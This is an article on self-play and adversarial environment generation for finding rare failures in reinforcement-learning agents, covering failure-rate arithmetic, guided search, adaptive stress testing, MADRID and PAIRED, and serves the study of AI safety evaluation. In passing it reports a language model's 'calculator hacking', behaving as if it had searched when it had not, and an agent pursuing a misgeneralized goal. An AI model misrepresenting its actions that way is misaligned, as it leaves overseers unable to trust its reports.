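# Self-play and adversarial environment generation for exposing unsafe edge cases in reinforcement learning

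## Why average performance hides rare failures

Self-play and adversarial environment generation both train an artificial agent against a second system that keeps searching for its weak points. In self-play, the second system is an opponent, often a copy of the agent. In adversarial environment generation, it designs the mazes, tracks or terrain that the agent has to cope with. Both methods can make agents more capable. They are useful for safety because a system rewarded when the agent fails will find failures, and ordinary testing might have missed some of them.

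In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a drive, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Most methods shrink later rewards a little, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Over many episodes, training adjusts the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

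Nearly all reinforcement learning training happens in a simulator, because practice in the real world is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. Developers can vary the simulator's settings, such as where the walls stand or how slippery the floor is. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) calls these settings the free parameters of the environment. Giving each one a fixed value produces a single level. The agent in training, called the learner here, practises on a distribution of levels. Under domain randomization, the simplest scheme, the simulator draws each level at random from a fixed distribution.

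Training optimizes the expected return, an average over levels weighted by how often the distribution produces each one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) calls this objective "risk neutral" and warns that many policies trained on it are likely to fail when the environment changes.

A rare failure barely changes the average score. Suppose a learner earns 100 points for each completed episode and nothing for a crash, and it crashes once in 100,000 episodes. Its average score is 99.999, so eliminating the crashes would add only 0.001 points. A penalty of a million points per crash would lower the average by about ten points, which is enough to notice. But the learner has to experience a crash to learn from it, and it would crash only about three times in 300,000 training episodes.

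Edge cases are situations that are rare in training or testing and likely to make the learner fail. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, think that listing them all in advance may be impractical or impossible. They also point out that a policy that does well on average over random levels is not guaranteed to do well on any particular hard level.

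### Three ways to fail

The type of failure affects both how to fix it and how likely it is to be found. The simplest type is a lack of ability, where the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible in an unfamiliar level.

An agent can also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent lacks the abilities that the intended goal requires.

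The distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters because fixing the first may not fix the second, and may make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using learned models of the world and of reward. Improving the world model should reduce the agent's mistakes, but if the reward model is wrong, it also helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Langosco and colleagues suspect that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous than incompetence because an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

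Another kind of failure is exploitation, in which an opponent steers the agent into trouble. Samvelyan tested TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football whose developers had described it as mastering the game, and found positions in which an opponent tricked it into shooting at its own goal. The weakness being exploited may be an ordinary gap in skill. The agent might encounter that gap by chance only once in 100,000 episodes, but an opponent who has found it may be able to reproduce it in every game.

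### The arithmetic of a clean test record

Leave opponents aside for a moment and suppose that failures strike at random, with probability p in each episode. The chance that n test episodes show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). For a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes the figures are these:

| Episodes | Failures to expect | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
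| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | below 0.01% |

A developer who runs 10,000 test episodes on a system that fails once in 100,000 will probably see no failures, release the system, and then meet about ten failures in the first million episodes of use. The developer also doesn't know the true failure rate. Ten thousand episodes without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the actual rate in this example.

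Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using somewhat under 300,000 episodes for each. The median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing that agent on as many random episodes as it was trained on would still have had a six or seven per cent chance of finding no falls, and the expected time to the first fall was 77 hours of simulation.

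They also compared 50 policies saved at different points in training. In a random evaluation of 500,000 episodes, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test could not separate the robust policies from the fragile ones. The last policy was not a safe choice either. Average return usually rises fairly steadily during training, but the failure rate of these policies went up and down, as one would expect if failures were too rare to affect learning.

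Testing for rare failures becomes impractical in physical systems. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car maker that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To be reasonably sure that the car meets that standard, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles.

The same arithmetic applies to language models at a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Because some queries are riskier than others, the paper gives each one its own probability pᵢ of producing the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few queries with unusually large pᵢ often account for much of that chance. *Rare Event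 Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

All of this assumes that use resembles testing. The table is too optimistic if users bring situations that the test distribution seldom or never produced, and it hardly applies against someone who deliberately exploits the system's weaknesses.

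Failures tend to cluster, which makes them easier to find. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models school mathematics problems built from templates, varying the names and numbers. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred on problems containing a single value, the fraction 2/7. A system that learns where errors cluster can reach them in far fewer tries than random sampling, which no search could beat if the errors were spread evenly across all inputs. High scores also hid a 2.4-fold difference in failure rates between two models, which were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same template but failed about 0.025% and 0.061% of the time.

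### An adversary that follows the learner

An adversary here is a second learned system or a search procedure that is rewarded for finding situations in which the learner does badly. A fixed list of hard cases can do part of this job, but the learner soon masters it. Pinto and colleagues note that the learner could also overfit to a fixed adversary's particular strategies, so they trained the two in alternation. The adversary stays frozen for some iterations while the learner improves against it, then the learner stays frozen while the adversary improves, and the cycle repeats. Once the learner has fixed one weakness, the adversary gets no more reward from it and has to find another.

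Some adversaries act inside the environment, as an opponent in a board game does. Pinto and colleagues built one that pushed on simulated robots as they moved, for instance at the foot of a one-legged hopper. Other adversaries design the environment, such as the one Dennis and colleagues used to place the obstacles in a maze that the learner then had to cross.

An adversary that pushes a robot or designs a maze can make the learner fail without revealing anything about it. A strong enough push will topple any robot, and no learner can escape a maze with its exit walled off. Pinto and colleagues limited the force the adversary could apply. Dennis and colleagues rewarded the designer for regret, the gap between the learner's return and the best return possible on that level, which is zero when the maze can't be solved.

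In game theory, a game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Suppose the learner guards a building with two doors and can watch only one, while an intruder picks a door to enter by. The intruder's payoff is the learner's payoff with the sign reversed.

| | Intruder goes left | Intruder goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner guards left** | +1 | −1 |
| **Learner guards right** | −1 | +1 |

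A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. If the intruders in training go left 99% of the time, the learner's best response is to always guard the left door, which earns a high average payoff of 0.98. The intruder's best response to that strategy is to always go right, so the learner then scores −1 every time.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In this game's equilibrium, both sides toss a fair coin to choose a door, and the average score is 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games have an equilibrium if players may randomise, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. The learner that scores 0.98 looks better than the one that scores 0 until an opponent tries the other door. Exploitability measures this weakness as, roughly, how much a best response can gain over perfect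 play.

In large games, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, where the learner would hold up as well as possible against every adversary the game allows. Checking whether it has reached one is also difficult, because this requires computing a best response to the learner, which is hard in general. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether adversarial training works as a safety measure.

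### What would count as evidence

The experiments must show whether the adversary finds failures before release that would otherwise have appeared afterward. A better average score in training does not show this. A long list of failures may not either, because an adversary will find many faults in a half-trained learner that further training would have removed anyway. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing trained agents, deals with two versions of this problem. Failure labels recorded during training become outdated, and a search that starts from known failures can simply replay them. The remedy, and the minimum standard for any claim of discovery, is to rerun every case on the final agent and count only the failures that are new.

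A stronger test is to deliberately build a flaw into the learner and see whether the adversary can find it without any information about it. Training the agent with the coin at the end of the level would work, since the researchers would know exactly which levels expose the flaw. However, a flaw that someone thought to plant may be easier to find than one nobody thought of.

Researchers can also freeze the trained learner and train a new adversary against it from scratch, preferably by a different method. If the new adversary wins quickly, the original one missed weaknesses in the learner. How much a failed attack shows about the learner's robustness depends on the effort put into the attack.

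The most direct evidence comes from comparing what developers found before release with what went wrong afterwards, which requires them to record a prediction before seeing the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this, although it used no adversary. The OpenAI team took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply, and estimated how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. They changed their method after the release, but fixed their estimates before inspecting the production figures. They then applied the same graders to real traffic.

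One forecast was far too low. It put "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2. The method can also miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million (the 90% row of the table above). An adversary would have to find the failures that the simulation misses. To show that it had, developers would need to keep a dated list of what it found, and someone would have to check after each incident whether the failure was on the list.

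## Searching a trained policy for its failures

The simplest target for an adversary is a policy that has finished training and no longer changes. Its weak points stay fixed during the search, and every failure found is in the version the developer means to release. Starting the search is hard because it learns from failures, and against a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes, it could run for days before finding one.

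### Learning from the agent's earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues addressed this problem by using data from training, when the agent still failed often. For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition, the outcome, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They dropped the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very frequently, and fitted a neural network to the last 150,000 or 200,000. The network, f, takes a starting condition and a description of the agent, and outputs the probability that the agent will fail from that condition.

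To find a failure of the final agent, the search repeats four steps:

1. Draw a large batch of starting conditions at random (1,000 in one task, 10,000 in the other).
2. Use f to predict the final agent's chance of failure from each.
3. Run the agent once from the condition with the highest prediction.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw a new batch and try again.

Almost all the computation goes into running the simulator, so screening thousands of conditions with f adds little to the total. Drawing a new batch each time also protects the search against errors in f, since the condition with the highest prediction overall might be one where f is wrong.

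One task was a car-racing simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other was the standing humanoid, which started in varying poses. The table gives the median over five agents in each task.

| | Episodes to first failure, random testing | Episodes to first failure, guided search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
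| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The saving in time is smaller because training f also takes time. For the humanoid, training took 70 minutes and the search about six minutes, against 77 hours for random testing, so the whole procedure was 61 times faster. For driving, it was 27 times faster. Both searches used only starting conditions that ordinary testing could also have produced, so none of the failures came from an outlandish input.

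### Estimating how often the agent fails

A developer also needs to know how common the failures are, and a search that deliberately picks hard cases gives a far too gloomy answer. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each episode gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the estimated failure rate over n episodes is

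p̂ = (1/n) × [w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ],

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i ended in failure and 0 if it did not. The estimate is right on average for any Q that leaves every possible failure some chance of appearing.

Suppose 1% of the humanoid's starting poses are awkward, and it falls from one awkward pose in 1,000 and never from an ordinary one. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If the tester instead draws awkward poses half the time, each awkward pose gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary pose a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 10,000 episodes, the tester can expect 5,000 awkward poses and five falls. The resulting estimate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. A random test of the same length would probably produce no falls.

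The same weights make a mistaken predictor dangerous. If the humanoid fell once from a pose the predictor rated safe, that fall would count 99 times as much as a fall from an awkward pose, and the estimate would rise about twentyfold. If such falls were possible but none occurred, the estimate would be too low and no one could tell from the data.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), where f is the true probability of failure. A tester can sample this way by drawing conditions from P and keeping each one with probability √f(x). They needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. These 14-fold and 34-fold savings are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because a search can stop after one failure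 while an estimate must account for all the ways the agent can fail.

### Do early agents fail where the final one does?

The method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. In the ideal case, the probability of failure is a product g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how hard the starting condition is and h measures how fragile the agent is. An agent that fails a thousand times as often then provides a thousand times as many examples of failure for learning g. Errors in h don't change the ranking of conditions, because they raise or lower all the predictions together.

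The failure-rate estimates test this assumption. Uesato and colleagues measured the true rates separately, using five million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The guided estimates were not too low and did not vary widely between runs, as they would have if the final agents had mostly failed where earlier ones succeeded. A factor of three is a loose standard, since an estimator that missed half the failures could still meet it, but the guided method also beat random testing at tighter tolerances.

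Rerunning the final agent on the exact conditions that had caused failures in training was simpler but worked less well. For the humanoid, it usually found a failure sooner than random testing did, but one of the five agents handled every old case but still failed on others. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that the test could produce, and none of them recurred. The final agents had learned those particular cases without becoming safe on similar ones, which a predictor can still find.

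This assumption has limits. Developers often release a policy that differs slightly from the one that acted during training. In *BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training simulated humanoids to copy recorded movements, the training policy acts with added noise under randomized conditions, while the deployed policy uses a running average of the network's weights. Its failure statistics therefore come from separate tests of the deployed policy. Some failures also never appear during training. The agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin never encountered a misplaced coin in training, so f could not have learned from the training record that such levels were risky, and a search restricted to the training levels would never have tried one.

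### Searching for the likeliest accident

Uesato and colleagues chose only how an episode began. Accidents can also build up over many steps, through a gust of wind, a late reaction or a run of bad sensor readings. Adaptive stress testing treats the choice of these disturbances as a reinforcement-learning problem of its own. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a project led from NASA's Ames Research Center, gave the adversary a reward with three parts:

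- At every step before the end, it receives log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the disturbance it has just chosen.
- If the episode ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the episode ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far the system stayed from failing.

The miss distance lets the adversary measure how close it is to causing a failure, even before its first success. The log-probability term makes it favor plausible accidents, because adding the logs of the steps' probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each are penalized less than one with a probability of 0.001. Without this term the results would be nearly worthless because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for any driver to avoid the crash.

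Researchers used an adversary to search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and supplied the software in compiled form, with its internal state hidden. The adversary therefore controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. It searched sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising branches more often but still samples less-explored ones.

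The search looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found them in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to the first warning, so obeying it brought them closer together. Others occurred only when pilots flew in ways that real pilots rarely do. Where the search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

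One three-aircraft failure came from a genuine design fault. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then an instruction to follow the same climb rate, which left them no farther apart vertically. This shows that the method can find a real fault in a mature system before release. The developers already knew about the fault and were working on it, so it isn't evidence that the method found something nobody had thought of.

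Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found 28 near-collisions among 27,000 flight paths. When they searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found 39. These counts are not accident rates, because the search was looking for failures. But the comparison agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X was the safer system. It also showed the developers a drawback of ACAS X, which warns later to avoid needless alerts. This sometimes reduces safety when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

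### From simple driving models to a commercial truck

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found likelier failures with less effort. For years, researchers tried these methods almost entirely on simple academic driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. That software picks its path with ranked rules and numerical optimization, but the search needs only its inputs and outputs, so it could be applied to a neural network in the same way.

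In the simulated scenario, a vehicle merged into the truck's lane while the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of random tests, while the commercial software had no crashes in 2,000 random tests.

Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with a method that learns to sample failures. The method uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network best known for producing images. They started with 500 random sequences of position errors, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and trained the model to produce more like them. They then drew 500 new sequences from the model and repeated the process. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) had earlier used a diffusion model to generate collisions with one other vehicle at a simulated crossroads.

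| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The 94.6% figure measures how strong the adversary was, not how dangerous the truck was. Adaptive stress testing readily produced collisions, but it used position errors far less likely than those from the diffusion model and tended to repeat one pattern of error. The diffusion model found only nine collisions, but they were more varied, and the errors behind them were about as likely as those in ordinary random testing. In four of the nine, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the truck was physically capable of. Better planning might have prevented the other five, and random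 testing found no such failures.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Even an adversary trained by reinforcement learning can fail to learn when several vehicles are on the road for minutes at a time, because nearly everything it observes is uneventful driving and informative moments are rare. Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They removed from the training data every moment at which no crash was in prospect over a short horizon, such as the next second, and joined up the remaining moments.

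In a first experiment, the adversary controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and earned 20 points for each crash. Its training data left out 80.5% of episodes entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. With this reduced data, the adversary learned to cause crashes, for instance by boxing the car in with three vehicles at once. The same algorithm made no progress when trained on the full data.

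The main experiment used importance sampling to measure the crash rate. The surrounding traffic drove as people do in recorded data, except that at selected moments one vehicle made a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times per ten million drives of 400 metres. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, requires about 30 crashes, or some 190 million drives. The traffic with learned hostile manoeuvres raised the raw crash rate to about one in 300 drives, and after weighting, 91,000 drives gave the same precision, a speed-up of about 2,000 times. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, and the crash rates matched the weighted estimates, both overall and for separate types of crash.

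The headline speed-up of 100,000 times comes from test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, while ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million. Nobody could run that many tests, so this speed-up could not be checked directly the way the simulation results were. Both results cover only other vehicles and the shape of the road, not weather, damaged road signs or other hazards.

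When Feng and colleagues trained the traffic on data from its own changing policy, crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. An adversary that concentrates on the crashes it can already cause may neglect others. They corrected the problem by collecting all the data with a policy that stayed the same throughout.

### Keeping many different failures

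Quality-diversity search addresses this narrowness by dividing the possible situations into cells according to some visible feature and keeping the worst failure found in each cell. A severe failure in one cell therefore can't displace a milder one in another. The most common version, MAP-Elites, picks a stored situation at random, changes it slightly, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It stores the new situation there if the cell is empty or if the new situation scores better than the one already there.

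*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to find where TiZero, which had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, fails at football. Its method, MADRID, describes a level by the positions of the ball and 20 players, and sorts levels into 160 cells by where the ball is on the pitch. It makes small random changes to the positions and runs the game from there for up to 128 steps.

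The score has to separate TiZero's mistakes from hopeless positions. Regret would do this, but calculating it requires the best possible policy for football, which nobody knows. MADRID instead uses 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots supplied with the game. A goal counts +1 and a goal conceded −1. The estimated regret is the reference policy's average result against TiZero minus TiZero's average result against a copy of itself, from the same position. If an old version scores in three games out of four and draws the other, while TiZero concedes in one of four against its copy and draws the rest, the estimate is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. The old version's result shows that the position was playable. Apart from chance, the true regret is at least as high as the estimate.

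Besides the own goals, the search found that TiZero handled the offside rule poorly and finished badly near the opponent's goal. Weaker policies did better in such positions, including some earlier versions of TiZero from its training. Individual entries in the archive may be unreliable, because each estimate comes from four repetitions of a game with a large element of chance, and keeping the highest score in every cell also keeps some that were high by luck. MADRID also places the players freely and, unlike adaptive stress testing, has no term for how likely a situation is, so it can show that TiZero plays a position badly but not that the position would ever arise in a match.

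The results also depend on how the cells are defined. Sorting by ball position spreads failures across the pitch, but it doesn't separate two different mistakes made in the same place. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) tests robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It sorts environments by the policy's internal representation of them, so two scenes that look different to a person but produce nearly the same internal state compete for one cell. The search objective is the sum of the highest failure rates across all cells, so finding the same weakness again adds little.

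### What a frozen policy leaves undone

These searches don't make the policy safer by themselves. The most direct use of their results is to choose between existing policies, though this can't produce a policy better than the best of them. Uesato and colleagues used their estimator to choose from the 50 saved humanoid policies, most of which random testing could not distinguish. The policy they selected was more than three times as robust as the one selected by random testing.

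The obvious next step is to train the policy on its failures. Uesato and colleagues had already done something similar by hand when they trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut the failure rate roughly 20-fold. A search could supply the hard cases automatically, but its results start to go out of date as soon as the policy changes. The retrained policy may handle every case on the list and still fail on similar ones, as the replayed failures showed, or it may have developed new weaknesses since the search. Training on the repetitive collisions from the truck study might protect the policy against only the one pattern of sensor error that the adversary had settled on.

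Recent methods repeat the search for failures during training. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) trains driverless cars on a curriculum of adversarial traffic, with a penalty that keeps the other vehicles close to normal driving. *BlinkMimic* uses a simpler method. After the first 1,000 training iterations, it tests the current deployable policy in a separate simulator every 125 iterations, running the whole library of movements and recording where the policy first fails. Older failures count for less with each sweep, and 15% of all practice episodes start at or shortly before the failure points in the latest record.

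## An adversary that designs environments

A search that runs throughout training has to choose new levels each time the policy changes. Dennis and colleagues called this task unsupervised environment design (UED) and defined it broadly enough to cover random as well as adversarial levels.

Let θ stand for a level and Θ for the set of all possible levels. If the environment's free parameters can change during an episode, θ is a sequence with one choice of values for each time step. An environment policy, Λ, takes the learner's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over levels:

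Λ(π) = a probability distribution over Θ

Training is a loop in which Λ supplies levels for the current policy, the learner practises on them, and the updated policy becomes the next input to Λ. The developer decides which settings can vary, though no one picks the individual levels. These settings limit what the adversary can expose, so one that can only move walls cannot show how the learner performs on a slippery floor.

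### Three rules for choosing levels

Developers seldom know which levels the learner will meet in use, or how often. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, and three of their rules correspond to three environment policies:

| Decision rule | Policy it selects | Levels that Λ supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | The one with the highest average return, counting all levels as equally likely | Every level with the same probability |
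| Maximin (Wald) | The one whose lowest return is highest | The level where the learner's return is lowest |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | The one whose largest regret is smallest | The level where the learner's regret is highest |

Laplace's rule gives domain randomization. Savage's rule depends on regret, which in symbols is:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U is the expected return and π* is the policy that does best on level θ.

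Dennis and colleagues prove a formal link between decision rules and levels. In a finite environment, any ranking of policies that meets two mild conditions is equivalent to ranking them by average return under some environment policy. The main condition is that a policy must rank above another if its worst result beats the other's best.

Suppose the simulator offers three levels:

| Level | Learner's return | Best possible return | Regret |
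|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Choosing levels at random puts two thirds of the practice on levels where the learner can't improve. An adversary that minimizes the learner's return always picks the sealed maze, where there is nothing to learn because every action earns the same. One that maximizes regret picks the solvable maze until the learner scores 0.8 there. Regret is then zero on all three levels, so the adversary has to build a new one.

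With millions of possible levels, random choice can miss even simple structures. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show that a learner trained on randomly placed obstacles could not reach the goal in a plain four-room layout. Random obstacles rarely line up into walls, so the learner had little practice walking around them.

Rewarding the adversary for regret also tends to produce easy levels before hard ones. In the maze experiments, the learner received 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the learner fails on two mazes, one solvable in 25 steps and the other in 125. Its regret is the best possible return minus its own return of 0, which is 0.91 on the first maze and 0.55 on the second. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest level that the learner can't yet solve, and it has to make the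 levels harder as the learner improves. This produces a good curriculum, but it is a drawback for finding edge cases, because a failure that occurs only on long, difficult levels will come up late in training or not at all.

### PAIRED, step by step

As in MADRID's search for TiZero's mistakes, the adversary can only estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second agent as a stand-in for the best policy. It trains three neural networks from scratch: the adversary, the learner (the "protagonist") and the stand-in (the "antagonist"). Each round has five steps:

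1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it had a grid of 13 × 13 tiles, on which it placed the starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 obstacles one at a time.
2. The learner plays the level several times.
3. The antagonist plays the same level several times.
4. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return.
5. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.

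If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.5 and 0.8 and the learner's are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a sealed maze both agents score 0 every time, so the adversary gets no reward for building one.

The estimate uses the antagonist's best run because a single success proves that the level can be solved. Suppose both agents solve a level half the time, a success counts as 1, and each gets four tries. If a perfect policy would always succeed, the learner's true regret is 0.5. Subtracting the learner's average from the antagonist's average would give about 0, while subtracting it from the antagonist's best run gives about 0.44. In a game of chance, however, one lucky run can make a level look more solvable than it is.

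The learner's reward in step 5 is noisy because it depends partly on how well the antagonist played. Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on the ordinary return and using regret only for the adversary. Learners trained this way solved more complex mazes, although the learners in the main transfer tests had trained on regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED in the simpler form, with both agents maximizing their ordinary return.

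### What the theorem guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy chosen by minimax regret succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that three conditions hold:

- Every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the worst success earns more than the best failure.
- The rewards for different successes vary by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and so do the rewards for different failures.
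- Some single policy succeeds on every solvable level.

The proof compares each policy's regret with the gap, C. The policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret below C on every level, because it and the best possible policy either both succeed or both fail. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret therefore can't fail on a solvable level.

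Ranking policies by average return gives no such guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one steady policy scores 75, which counts as a success, on each of five levels. Five risky policies each score 100 on four of the levels and fail on the remaining one, which is different for each policy.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
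| Steady policy | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| One of the risky policies | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The average favours the risky policies, and changing how often each level appears doesn't help, because at least one risky policy will still average 80 or more. Maximin can also go wrong, because it compares policies only by their worst results. It ranks a policy that scores 0 on both of two levels above one that scores 100 on one and −1 on the other.

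The paper's maze experiments don't meet the second condition. Rewards for success range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. The minimax regret policy could therefore be one that is quick in short mazes and fails in some long ones. A smaller bonus for speed would fix this. If successes earned between 0.6 and 1, the spread would be 0.4 and the gap 0.6, and an adversary maximising regret would still choose easy levels first.

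The third condition fails when two levels look the same to the learner but need different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden at the left or right end. A right guess earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The learner can do no better than guess, so it earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1 in both versions. In the example's ordinary mazes, regret never exceeds 0.9. At equilibrium, the adversary therefore supplies only the two T-mazes, each half the time, and the learner may never become good at ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It is a serious fault in a safety search because the adversary keeps producing a failure that training cannot remove and neglects others that training could.

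Their remedy, ReMiDi, keeps the learner's behaviour on the levels already chosen, trains a new adversary on the rest, and repeats the process. They prove that each repetition preserves the learner's regret on the earlier levels and never raises its worst-case regret on the others.

When all three conditions hold, PAIRED still has to find the minimax-regret policy. A second theorem shows that it does if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the learner. The proof treats the two as a single player in a zero-sum game against the learner. If they don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

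The proof also assumes a finite list of policies, but PAIRED adjusts neural network weights in small steps. Monette, Letcher and colleagues argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that this process is unlikely to converge to an equilibrium. The learner's and the adversary's objectives both have many local maxima and minima, so the usual convergence results don't apply.

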